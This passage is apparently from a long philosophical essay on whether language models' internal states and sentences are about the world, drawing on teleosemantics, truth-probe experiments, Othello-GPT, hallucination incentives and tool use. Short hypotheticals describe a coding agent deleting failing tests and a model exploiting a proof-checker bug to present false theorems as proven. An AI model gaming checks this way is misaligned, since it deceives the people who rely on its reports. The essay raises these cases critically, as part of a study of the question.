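Hearts acquire their function in a similar way. They make a thumping sound as well as pump blood, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so a heart that thumps without pumping has failed to perform its function.

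In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by pure chance, turning a dead tree into an exact copy of him. This Swampman walks home and greets Davidson's friends. But teleosemantics bases functions on history, and Swampman has no history, so the theory implies that Swampman's states have no functions and that he isn't thinking about the friends or anything else. Many philosophers find that absurd, although Davidson himself accepted that Swampman would have no thoughts. Defenders of teleosemantics reply that they are explaining actual creatures, all of which have histories.

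### From frogs to vectors

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) apply this theory to language models. They start from a puzzle by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in which someone who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each word leads only to more words, never to an actual dog or tree. A model seems to be stuck in the same way, with vectors in place of words.

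On this account, a state refers to something in the world only if it carries information about that thing and selection kept the state because carrying that information helped. The selection can happen through evolution, learning or training. If such a state helps to produce a sentence, the sentence inherits the state's connection to the world.

Models meet the information condition fairly easily, because people who live in the world wrote the training text. The chain is indirect, but so is most people's connection to enriched uranium, which they have only heard or read about. Selection is harder, because predicting the next token seems to be a job entirely within language. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a state can also have a further function, which it performs *by* helping to predict tokens. Their main argument appeals to post-training:

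1. In post-training, developers reward answers partly for being accurate.
2. Whether an answer is accurate depends on how the world is.
3. Training keeps some internal states because the information they carry helps to produce accurate answers.
4. So those states acquire the function of carrying information about the world.
5. So they, and the sentences they help to produce, are about the world.

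Suppose raters prefer "Madrid" to "Barcelona" as the capital of Spain. A state that carries information about which city is the capital will tend to survive training. If that state later leads the model to write "Barcelona", it has failed at its function, so the theory allows for hallucinations. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only this much, not that models understand language, perform linguistic acts or have any idea of truth.

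The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is relatively marginal. Most of what impresses people about models comes from pretraining, so it would be odd if fine-tuning determined whether a model's states are about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that impressive performance and content are separate matters, since many simple animals have states with content. The reply is fair, but one of their own examples raises the same oddity. Two models have exactly the same weights, so they give every continuation the same probability. One acquired its weights through pretraining and post-training, and the other, by a fluke, through pretraining alone. If a state in the first model is about Madrid because of post-training, the same state in the second is about nothing. A model that got these weights by chance, without any training, would be a Swampman, and none of its states would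 have content until some training gave them a function.

### What prediction selects for

Patrick Butlin doubts that prediction could give states this kind of function. In *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021), he argues that language models can't understand human languages because they perform only linguistic tasks. He is more hopeful about chatbots, because the content of a person's concept can depend on how other people use the word. A patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh is still thinking about arthritis, although doctors use the word only for joints. A chatbot's lack of perception might likewise be a case of incomplete understanding.

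Coelho Mollo and Millière have a second argument, which doesn't depend on post-training. There are far more ways to describe the world than facts about it. If people state the capital of each of 200 countries in the same 100 wordings, a model that memorised every sentence would have to store 20,000 items. A model that stored the 200 facts and 100 wordings separately would need only 300, and it could also predict combinations that weren't in its training data. Since a model has a limited number of weights, training should favour states that track the facts behind the text.

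They make this argument more tentatively, and think it most plausible for cases like board games, where strict rules connect the text to what it describes. Experimenters have found states that track the board in models trained only on lists of moves. The argument is less clear-cut for capitals, because the best prediction reproduces people's mistakes about them. So one could say that the state's function is to track what people *write* about Spain's capital. This is the disjunction problem again, with "true" and "written" as the alternatives instead of "fly" and "bee".

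### Borrowed contact and borrowed purposes

Post-training may only change a model's function from producing text that people would write to producing text that they approve of. *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2023) argues that teleosemantics earned its credibility on animals like the frog, which goes hungry if it mistakes a shadow for a fly. The world selects the frog's states directly, but a model's states survive if they lead to text that satisfies people, so the model has contact with the world only through its raters.

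Cojocariu imagines settlers on Mars who bring a model from Earth. The settlers soon stop using "outside" to mean a place where one can breathe, but the model still outputs advice to step outside for some fresh air. He compares the model to a map of Earth, which can't guide the settlers on Mars.

The settlers could tell the model where it is, and a good model would then change its advice. Someone who woke up on Mars believing he was still in Ohio would give the same bad advice, and his words would still be about the air outside. The point about selection is stronger, but it isn't decisive either. A handler's approval shapes the behaviour of a dog trained to find explosives, and the dog still learns to detect explosives, though unlike a model trained only on text, it can smell them. So a state shaped by someone else's approval can still track the world if that approval depends closely enough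 on how the world is.

Another proposal drops training history altogether. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, points out that models are artefacts and suggests that their functions come from the people who design, deploy or use them. A chatbot deployed to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict text. An internal component then has the function of doing whatever it does to help, even if nobody knows what that is. Roman concrete, for example, lasts in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist cracking. On this account, forming those plates was the minerals' function, even though the Romans knew nothing about them.

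These *deployment functions* fit how researchers study models, since researchers usually want to know how a component contributes to the model's current uses. These functions would also give the Swampman model content as soon as somebody used it to look up trains. But people use the same weights for very different jobs. If a novelist asks for a story set in an imaginary Spain whose capital is Barcelona, and a pupil asks for help with homework, does the same internal state have a different function in each conversation? The proposal also gives up on the kind of meaning Harnad's puzzle was about, which doesn't depend on human beings. A slow watch is wrong because people use it to tell the time, but their purposes don't make the watch correct itself.

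### Working properly and getting things right

John Haugeland thought that no function, whatever its source, could supply the standard of truth. Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, sets out his example from "Truth and Rule-Following" (1998). A species of bird evolved where most yellow butterflies are poisonous and most others are safe, and it has a mechanism for detecting and avoiding yellow ones. One day a healthy bird, in good light, rejects a rare yellow butterfly that would have made a good meal. Haugeland's argument is roughly this:

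1. A functional norm requires the bird to respond as healthy birds of its kind do in normal conditions.
2. Healthy birds avoid yellow butterflies, and this bird did so.
3. So the bird met the norm, and there are no grounds for saying that it *mistook* the butterfly for a poisonous one.
4. Someone who tells us how things are can be in perfect working order and still be mistaken.
5. So the norm of truth is not a functional norm.

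A defender of teleosemantics will reject the third step, arguing that avoiding yellow butterflies helped the birds' ancestors because those butterflies were poisonous. On this view, the bird's state represents poison, and this time it was wrong. Toribio agrees that the bird got something wrong without malfunctioning. She compares it to a person with good eyesight who falls on the stairs because an optical illusion makes twelve steps look like ten. She calls such cases *mindless misrepresentation*.

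Haugeland therefore seems to be wrong that functions leave no room for error without malfunction. But a mechanism can still serve its function while producing mostly false outputs, as a predator alarm shows. Suppose that a rabbit loses 1 unit of energy by running away and 100 by staying put when a fox is there. The rabbit does best to run whenever the chance of a fox is above 1 in 100. If the chance is 2 in 100 each time the alarm goes off, then 98 of every 100 alarms are false even though the mechanism is working perfectly. Each alarm can be assessed as true or false, depending on whether a fox is there, but selection favours a policy that makes nearly all of the alarms false.

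Toribio thinks that functions can't explain culpable error. Joe, a trained logician, knows that London is larger than Paris and has just learned that Paris is larger than St Louis. He then asserts that St Louis is larger than London. His assertion is false even if nothing he ever does depends on the size of St Louis. We can also ask Joe for his reasons, and he can see where they fail. He should have done better, but it would be silly to say that of the bird. In the terms used here, the bird's response is only assessable, while Joe is accountable for his assertion.

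### Giving a damn

Haugeland's own account of truth begins with what it takes for an object to resist what we say about it. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* explains the account with a deer. From across a field you take an animal for a deer, but when you get closer it looks like a cow. These two findings don't conflict until you add a standard, namely that deer don't turn into cows. With the standard in place, the later looks count against the earlier one. The argument then goes as follows:

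1. A finding can be wrong about an object only if something could count against it.
2. Other findings count against it only given a standard that rules out some combinations.
3. The standard does this only for someone who won't simply drop it when findings conflict.
4. So only someone committed to such a standard is held to objects.

Haugeland thinks other people's agreement can't replace this commitment. If everyone in a village changes how they greet each other, the new greeting is correct, but they could all be wrong about what is standing in the field.

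*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* objects that Haugeland makes the standards immune to error. If we discovered that all cats had always been robots, then on his account we would have to conclude that there are no cats, because being an animal was part of the standard. It seems more natural to say that cats exist and that we were wrong about them. This is a good objection to treating any one standard as beyond question. It weakens the third step less, because a person who gave up whichever standard was inconvenient would still never discover her mistakes.

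Suppose a model working as a coding agent writes a program that fails a test. It can look for the fault in the program or delete the test. An agent that deletes tests whenever they fail holds the program to no standard, but one that keeps looking for the fault, even when deleting the test would be quicker and nobody would notice, behaves as though it were committed to a standard.

Haugeland wanted more than this behaviour, and complained that computers don't *give a damn*. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) develops the remark using Martin Heidegger's philosophy, and argues that only a being that cares about its world and can take responsibility is capable of understanding. Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, defended a related view in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He distinguished *reckoning*, the calculation at which computers excel, from *judgment*.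 A system capable of judgment would have to distinguish its own picture of a thing from the thing itself, defer to the thing when the two differed, and have a stake in the outcome. For Smith, an arithmetic program can get every sum right without caring about the world in which the sums matter.

But deferring to things doesn't seem to require caring about truth. A railway clerk with no interest in trains or passengers might still check every line of the timetable because he will lose his job if it is wrong. The facts guide what he writes, even though he cares only about his wages. Guidance by the facts may not require a stake either, since a thermometer that tests itself has nothing to lose. Having a stake may matter more to whether we can hold someone responsible than to whether the facts guide them.

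Papineau (1999) offers naturalists a way to separate truth from obligation. He suggests that if people ought to judge truly, that may be because truth is morally valuable or because they want it. The "ought" then comes from the value of truth and doesn't have to be part of what makes a state true or false. A model's state could therefore be false about Madrid without the model violating any obligation. Smith and Haugeland would reply that such a state isn't really about Madrid. The fox alarm makes that reply hard to accept, unless one also accepts that the rabbit never gets anything wrong.

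Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, hold that ChatGPT itself aims at truth. One of their strategies is to turn sceptical arguments round. A sceptic might say that whatever answers questions aims at truth, that ChatGPT doesn't aim at truth, and that it therefore doesn't answer questions. Someone who follows their strategy can argue in the other direction:

1. Whatever answers questions aims at truth.
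2. ChatGPT answers questions.
3. So ChatGPT aims at truth.

Both arguments are valid, so the choice between them depends on whether the sceptic's denial or the user's observation is better supported. Like Lederman and Mahowald, Cappelen and Dever warn against treating errors as evidence that there is no mind.

This is a good reply to anyone who argues only from the fact that chatbots make mistakes. The pattern of mistakes is better evidence. A system that aims at truth should make most of its errors where the truth is hard to find out, while one that aims at a score should also make errors wherever a falsehood scores better.

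### When a falsehood scores better

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that ordinary grading rewards models for guessing when they are uncertain. Most of the tests that developers use to compare models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. On a hundred such questions, a model that always guesses makes about 70 false statements but scores about 30, which ranks it above a model that makes no false statements because it always says "I don't know".

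The result changes if a wrong answer costs 3 points:

| Chance of being right | Guess, no penalty | Guess, penalty of 3 | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −1.8 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |

For the top row, the sum is 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8. With a penalty of 3, guessing improves the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty in the instructions, so that a model can determine the confidence required to answer.

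The penalty changes only which answer scores best, not the questions or what the model can work out. A student who guesses in an exam isn't deceiving the examiner, who knows the rules, but a passenger who asks a chatbot about the last train doesn't know that its answer may be a guess made under similar rules. Responding to penalties doesn't prove that a model is indifferent to truth, since people are also more careful about what they say when a mistake will hurt them. Researchers have tried to measure such indifference separately.

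Human raters can prefer a false answer to a true one even when the model has good information. Suppose a user asks why scholars at the Spanish court opposed Columbus's voyage. One answer is that they thought the earth was flat and expected him to sail off the edge. The other is that they knew the earth was round and thought, correctly, that Asia was much further away than he claimed. Imagine 70 of 100 raters prefer the flat-earth answer because it is vividly written and they remember it from school.

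A common method sets the gap in reward between two answers at the natural logarithm of the odds, here ln(70 ÷ 30), or about 0.85. In the ideal case, training then multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(0.85 ÷ β), where β controls how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour. If the two answers were equally likely initially and β is 0.5, the odds become about 5.4 to 1, so the model gives the false answer about 84% of the time.

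The Columbus case also affects the argument from post-training, which holds that training keeps a state because it carries information about the world. In this case, a state that tracked what raters believe about Columbus would receive more reward than one that tracked what happened. The two states do equally well where raters know the facts, which may be nearly always, but where the two differ, training favours the one that tracks belief. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this result because they restrict their claim to subjects on which developers have emphasised accuracy. Raters' approval would also match the truth much more closely if they looked up the history before choosing.

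### A proof that a computer can check

Some tasks can be graded without a rater. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. After several independent checks, the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

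Lean's core checker is a fairly small program that applies fixed rules. If one line of a proof establishes A and another establishes that A implies B, the checker accepts B. The result doesn't depend on how likely B sounds, whether a famous mathematician believes it, or who or what wrote the proof. Charm could sway the raters in the Columbus case, but the checker rejects a proof with a gap, however persuasive it is.

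People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches what Riemann meant. A model could prove an easier statement that looked similar, and the checker would accept the proof. The statement is only a few lines long, so mathematicians can read it without reading the other 17 million. The proof is therefore answerable to meaning as well as to mathematical fact, and the checker tests only whether the conclusion follows.

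If Lean's axioms are true and its checker has no bugs, every statement whose proof it accepts is true. But Gödel's incompleteness theorems imply that some truths of arithmetic can't be proved from those axioms. Developers who reward a model for proofs that Lean accepts are therefore selecting for provability, which guarantees truth but isn't the same property.

Whether such a model is guided by truth, or was merely selected by a test that happens to agree with truth, depends partly on when the checking takes place. If the proof checker Lean is used only in training, it affects what the model writes afterwards much as past meals affect where a frog strikes. But a model can also run Lean while it works, and when Lean rejects a step, the model withdraws it and tries another. The combined system, at least, is then guided by truth in the full sense used here, because it keeps or discards each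 step because of whether the step follows.

Training history can't settle whether a model, considered on its own, is guided by truth or only by passing the test. Most mathematicians spent years working for marks, but it would be a mistake to infer that only marks guide them now. A case where the test and the truth disagree would reveal more. Suppose a bug in the proof checker let through a proof that 0 = 1. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a model could use the bug to "prove" any theorem in a few lines. If it did so and presented the theorem as established, that would suggest it was guided by the checker's acceptance. If it instead reported the bug and kept looking for a real proof, even though this lowered its score, it would be doing what Haugeland asked of someone committed to getting it right.

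## Evidence that outputs depend on how the world is

When a chatbot gives the right time for the last train, it may have used the timetable, or it may have produced a time that often appears in text about trains. The answer can be identical in both cases, so to tell which happened, researchers have to find out what the answer depended on. They can change something inside the model and see whether the output changes, or change something outside it and ask again.

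### Reading a state and then changing it

Millière and Buckner argue that a state inside a model represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the model uses the information. A tree's rings carry information about past rainfall, but the tree doesn't use it, so the rings meet only the first condition. A representation must also be able to be wrong, and on most theories that depends on what training selected the state to do.

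Their example is grammatical number. In "The key to the cabinets is on the table", the verb is singular because "key" is, although "cabinets" stands closer to it. An experimenter who suspects that a model tracks the number of the subject can proceed like this:

1. Collect sentences with singular and plural subjects, and record the model's internal state just before the verb.
2. Train a *probe*, a simple classifier, to tell singular from plural by looking only at those states, and try it on new sentences. If it does well, the states carry the information.
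3. Remove the information about number from the state and leave the rest alone. If the verbs stop agreeing with their subjects, the model was using it.
4. Find a sentence that the model gets wrong, such as "The key to the cabinets are", and see whether the probe reads "plural". If it does, change the state to "singular" and see whether the model now writes "is".

The fourth step tests for misrepresentation. If correcting the state corrects the verb, the model probably erred because the state had the wrong value. If the probe read "singular" all along, the error had another cause.

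A state is a list of numbers, and the usual probe learns a weight for each one. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds the results and turns this score into a probability with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)). Suppose a state had only two numbers, and the probe had learned the weights (2, −1) for "plural". The state (1.5, 0.5) scores 2.5, or a 92% probability of plural, while (0.2, 1.4) scores −1, or 27%. The weights also define a direction in which an experimenter can push a state. Adding (2, −1) to the second state makes it (2.2, 0.4), which scores 4, or 98%. The experimenter then checks whether the model writes "are".

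### A board the model never saw

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used this method on a small model called Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Because a disc can change colour many times, a list of moves such as "E6, F4" doesn't directly show the current colour of each disc.

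The researchers trained the model on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. They gave it no rules or board, and nothing in its vocabulary of 60 squares indicated which ones were neighbours. After training, its top choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the untrained network. Memory can't explain this, because the top choice of a version trained without any games that began at C5, one of the four possible openings, was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

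Their best probe misread 1.7% of the squares, while probes on an untrained network misread about a quarter. They then edited the model's state in 1,000 positions so that the probe read one disc differently, and compared the model's top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Counting illegal moves included and legal moves left out, the model averaged 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 cases, where the altered board could never arise in a legal game, the edit still reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

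*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the finding with a story about a crow. After listening to people call out their Othello moves, the crow starts calling out moves itself, nearly all of them legal. On its perch you find two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the game. If you swapped one seed for the other kind and the crow then called a move that was legal only on the altered grid, it would be hard to deny that the crow was using the seeds.

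In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explained why the first team's simple linear probes had done badly. The team had trained the probes to distinguish black from white, but the model represents squares as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move. A linear probe using those categories classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for black and white. This supports Coelho Mollo and Millière's warning that the contents of a model's states may not match human concepts.

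Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the model sometimes arrived at the legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. When few squares are empty, it may use shortcuts that don't need the whole board. Editing the model's internal board state late in the game still changed the moves as expected, so the model seems to use both methods. Millière and Buckner report later work suggesting that even the board-tracking is a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules. That counts against a single algorithm more than it counts against representation, since such rules can still produce a state that tracks a square and affects the moves.

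Othello-GPT's states can therefore be assessed against the board, and they guide the model's output without tools or readers. But the moves in Othello completely determine the board, so the model's text contains all the information about its world. If someone wrote down a wrong move, the model would track the board implied by the transcript rather than the actual board.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

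In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues reported contrary evidence. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' later positions very accurately, then trained it a little further to output forces instead of positions. According to Newton, the force between a planet and its star is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A model that had based its predictions on this law should have learned to output forces easily. But the forces it produced fitted no sensible law, and the formula that described them best changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

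This is strong evidence that a model can predict excellently without learning the law behind the data, but weaker evidence that its states weren't about the planets at all. Kepler had no correct law of force when he described the planets' elliptical orbits, decades before Newton explained them, but his predictions about Mars were still about Mars. The test also measures what a model can easily learn to do next, so it could miss information that the model holds in a form that is hard to reuse.

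Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on models trained on Othello, and the models often reconstructed a board that was wrong but allowed the right next moves. Together with the late-game shortcuts, this suggests that a model trained on prediction learns to represent as much of the world as prediction requires, and may not represent facts that make no difference to the text.

### Directions that separate true from false

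Ordinary language has no game board against which to check a model's internal states, so many researchers have looked for states that track truth. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that a linear probe could separate a model's internal representations of true and false statements, and that the same probe often worked on new topics. Millière and Buckner summarise four conditions that Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein set for calling such a state belief-like. The state should be accurate and logically coherent, the same method should read it across different subjects, and the model should use it.

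In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of how predicting text could produce such a state, even though the loss has no term for truth. True statements tend to occur near other true statements. Suppose 90% of documents are careful, with 1% of their statements false, and the other 10% are careless, with half of their statements false. Before reading anything, a model should expect about 6% of statements to be false. After one false statement, the document is probably careless, and the chance that the next statement is false rises to about 43%. Distinguishing true statements from false ones therefore helps the model predict text. A one-layer model built to study this first memorised individual facts and only later came to separate true from false.

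The explanation partly answers the worry that training on prediction rewards only tracking what people write, but it doesn't help where careful writers share a mistake. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that their probes probably capture an overlap between facts and widely held beliefs.

A probe might also be picking up the wording of the statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks this by measuring how well a classifier does when it sees only the words. For example, Marks and Tegmark had trained probes on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, and tested them on statements about Spanish translations. The words-only classifier scored 0.49 there, no better than guessing, while the probes scored 0.97. The results look weaker for probes trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements. A words-only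 classifier gets every statement wrong in this test, because the same pair of numbers now has the opposite answer. The probe on a model with 13 billion weights did almost as badly, scoring 0.07, and the one on a 70-billion-weight model scored 0.55.

Negation is a good test of coherence, since anything that registers "Paris is in France" as true should register "Paris is not in France" as false. Levinstein and Herrmann found that earlier probes did worse than chance on negated statements. Bao and colleagues argue that the weakness lay in the models. They measured how often probes ranked a true statement above a false one (AUROC), where guessing scores 0.5, and counted any higher score as success. That is a low bar, but the results clearly improved from one model to the next. Probes trained on plain statements worked on negated ones for none of six topics in Llama-2-7B, for four in Llama-3.1-8B,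 and for all six in the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3.1.

How well a probe works also depends on the layer it is trained on. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of an 8-billion-weight Llama model. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" got negated statements almost exactly backwards, as though it registered only whether the city and the country belong together. In the middle layers, it sorted them correctly. A probe trained on counting statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. So the model carried information about which of the longer statements were true, but not along the same direction. The direction also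 changed considerably when the model was asked whether a statement was correct instead of just being shown it.

Phrasing can weaken the signal itself. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos to statements, translated them into French and Spanish, or rearranged them into Yoda's word order. The probes scored at least 0.96 on simple statements before these changes, and they got worse as the text became less like the models' training data. Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the altered statements, so the decline wasn't just a failure of old probes to transfer. The separation faded even for questions the model had answered correctly in their original form, whereas a person who knows that Paris is in France still knows it when "Paris" is misspelled.

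Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, try to reconcile the favourable and unfavourable results. Their probes transferred well between five kinds of truth, including definitions, facts about the world and facts within fiction, but almost entirely failed, scoring about 0.55, on answers that a model had changed to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all the kinds did well on all of them. They conclude that models contain a range of directions, from ones that work for every kind of truth to ones that work for a single kind.

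They also tested the fourth condition, use. Pushing an 8-billion-parameter model along a direction specific to one kind of truth raised the odds of a correct answer over an incorrect one by about 5% on average, while pushing it along the general direction lowered them by about 7%. So the model may hardly use the general direction, even though experimenters can read it and it best deserves the name "truth".

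### Truth, likelihood and familiarity

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, think that many of these directions track the answer to which the model assigns the most probability, not the correct one. They calculate an answer's probability by adding up the probabilities of all the ways the model could give it. Suppose a model assigns a total of 60% to Sydney as the capital of Australia and 40% to Canberra. On their hypothesis, the "correctness" direction points to Sydney, even though the capital is Canberra.

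One study separated whether an answer is correct from how likely the model is to give it. Probes did well when trained on questions where the model favoured the right answer, but when trained on questions where it favoured the wrong one, they did worse than a simple measure of the model's confidence, even though the labels were still accurate. Probes trained only on pairs of wrong answers, ranked by likelihood, could still pick out right answers on new questions. In one model, a single intervention designed to favour correct answers favoured wrong ones wherever the model already leaned towards them.

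This seriously challenges the claim that probes find truth. It is less of a challenge to the claim that they find something like belief, because beliefs can also be false. Someone can be sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia when it isn't. But an answer can be likely without anybody believing it. A model may favour "Sydney" because it has something like a belief that Sydney is the capital, or because people often write it, and these experiments don't distinguish the two.

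A model can also encode useful information without using it in its answers. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested a 2-billion-weight model with questions about places that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From the fifth layer on, a probe could separate invented names from real ones perfectly, but the model still made up an answer about 70% of the time. Shifting the model's activations along one direction that detected the invented names cut this to about 40%, while shifting them along another increased fabrication. The direction that produced refusals was almost at right angles to both. The researchers found a similar gap between detection and control in models with up to 9 billion weights.

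The signal also distinguished obscure real places from famous ones, so it probably tracks how familiar a name is. A real village that nobody had written about would produce much the same signal as Norlandia. Even so, a model that declined to answer whenever a name was unfamiliar would make fewer things up. The information was available but mostly didn't guide the output.

Together, the experiments on truth give good evidence that a model's states can be assessed against the facts, but patchy evidence that those states guide its answers. Most of the experiments used models far smaller than the best current ones. Bao and colleagues' results give some reason to expect larger models to do better on coherence, but none of this work tests whether the gap between having information and using it also closes as models get larger.

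### When the timetable changes

Suppose a railway brings in a new timetable in December, and the last train now leaves at 22:50 instead of 23:10. A model that finished training in the summer will go on giving 23:10, however well its internal states matched the old timetable. If the model is then connected to the railway's database, an experimenter can test whether its answer depends on the database by changing the entry, asking the same question again and checking whether the answer changes. This is the same kind of intervention as editing a disc in Othello-GPT, except that the experimenter makes the change outside the model.

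If the model's answer changes when the database does, it depends on the database. It also depends on the trains themselves only if the staff keep the database up to date. Even then, the search may return the weekday timetable on a Sunday, or the model may give the time it learned in training instead of the one it found. Running code leaves less room for such errors, since the computer produces a result that the model didn't write and can't change. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to models that control robots and learn from camera images and movements as well as text. Training keeps some of these models' states because they help the robot to change the world in a particular way.

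anotherpanacea uses an idea of Wilfrid Sellars's to explain why this matters. Sellars distinguished the reasons people give for a sentence from what he called *picturing*, a natural relation between sentences, taken as objects in the world, and the things they map. Suppose a harbour master writes a line in a book whenever a ship comes in. The lines then match the ships in number and order, because the ships led him to write them. The match would exist even if nobody ever asked him to justify an entry. On this view, a language needs both reasons and picturing. The argument about language models runs roughly as follows:

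1. Sentences picture the world only as part of a practice in which things in the world shape and correct what people write.
2. A model without tools inherits the results of other people's contact with things.
3. Between the prompt and the finished sentence, it has no route to the object that could show the sentence to be wrong.
4. So the model doesn't picture the world by itself, though a system that includes it and suitable tools can.

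The third step holds for the December timetable. It also holds for a historian who answers a question about Caesar from memory, since she can't check her answer against Caesar himself as she speaks. But she has checked such things before, and she can offer to look this one up. A model without tools can at most compare a claim with what it retains from its training, including how familiar a name is. This check against the written record would catch "Norlandia" but not a change of timetable. The argument therefore identifies a limit on how far current facts can guide the model's output, but it doesn't show that the model's sentences aren't about trains.

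When a model has tools, it is less obvious what the guidance belongs to. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the bearer of content is then the model, the whole software system around it or the process of using a tool over time. In the last-train example, at least, it seems fairly clear that the dependence on the timetable belongs to the system, because the answer stops following the timetable if someone disconnects the database. The model contributes the ability to search for the right thing and report what it finds, which it can also use with another database.

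### A case that didn't exist

A chatbot made up a case called "Matter of Bourguignon", which a lawyer then cited in her brief. The citation had the form of a real one, so a reader would know where to look for the case, but it didn't exist. anotherpanacea leans towards Bertrand Russell's account, on which "Matter of Bourguignon supports this claim" amounts to saying that there is such a case and that it supports the claim. On this account, the sentence is false because there is no such case, although one might think it can't be false because it isn't about anything. A search was enough to check the sentence against the facts.

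A model without tools can invent such a citation because it has learned what citations look like, and nothing in predicting the next token requires a case to exist. Searching a legal database first should help, but early products that did so still made many mistakes. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested leading legal research tools in 2024 and published the final results in 2025. The tools gave false or wrongly sourced answers to between 17% and 33% of the questions. If errors were independent, a lawyer who asked ten questions would have about an 84% chance of getting at least one bad answer at a 17% error rate, and nearly a 10% chance at a 1% error rate.

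Those figures describe 2024 products, and anotherpanacea reports using newer tools that would catch a mistake like Bourguignon. The easiest check for software is whether a case exists, since it can block any citation that has no match in the database. Checking whether a real case supports the brief's claim is harder, because that depends on what the judges' words mean and how they bear on the dispute. A system could cite only cases in the database and still misreport what they decided.

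The lawyer remains accountable however good the tools become. She would have failed in her duty to read the opinion even if the chatbot had happened to name a real case.

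## Whether a model's reasoning text works by what it says

Many current models write out reasoning text, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. Asked for 47 × 36, a model might write "47 × 30 = 1410, 47 × 6 = 282, 1410 + 282 = 1692" and then give 1692. When developers train models on tasks with checkable answers, they often reward only the final answer. So the reasoning text could help the model reach 1692 even if its meaning made no difference.

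This is close to Lewis's signalling game, with the same model as sender and receiver. The model writes a token, reads it back on the next pass, and earns reward if the final answer is right. Just as Revere could have swapped his lantern signals, the model could write "blue" wherever it now writes "282" and earn the same reward, as long as it then treated "blue" as 282. If the reasoning text is only a signal of this kind, the ordinary meaning of its words plays no part in how it helps the model reach the answer.

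### Three claims about one sum

Someone who says that a model reasons in words may be making any of three claims:

1. The working is *useful*. The model gets the answer right more often with it than without it.
2. The working is useful *because of what it says*. "47 × 6 = 282" helps because it states what 47 × 6 is.
3. The working is *faithful*. It reports how the model reached the answer.

A pupil copies 282 from her neighbour, writes "47 × 6 = 282" and then adds 282 to 1410. She has used the line for what it says, but her working isn't a faithful report of how she got 282, because it leaves out the copying.

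Suppose an experimenter stops a model before the final addition and changes what it has written:

| Working so far | Answer if the model only needs room to compute | Answer if it relies on what the working says |
|---|---|---|
| 47 × 30 = 1410, 47 × 6 = 282 | 1692 | 1692 |
| A row of dots | 1692 | A guess |
| 47 × 30 = 1410, 47 × 6 = 292 | 1692 | 1702 |

Researchers have run versions of all these tests, mostly on harder problems.

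### Rows of dots

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained small transformers to decide whether a list of numbers contained three entries whose digits add up to a multiple of 10 in every place. In the list 01, 10, 73 and 27, the last three entries qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10. On lists of twelve entries, models that answered immediately were right 66% of the time, which was close to guessing. Models that produced a row of dots first were right 100% of the time. The dots have no meaning, but each one gives the model another place to compute, so it can work on many of the sums in parallel.

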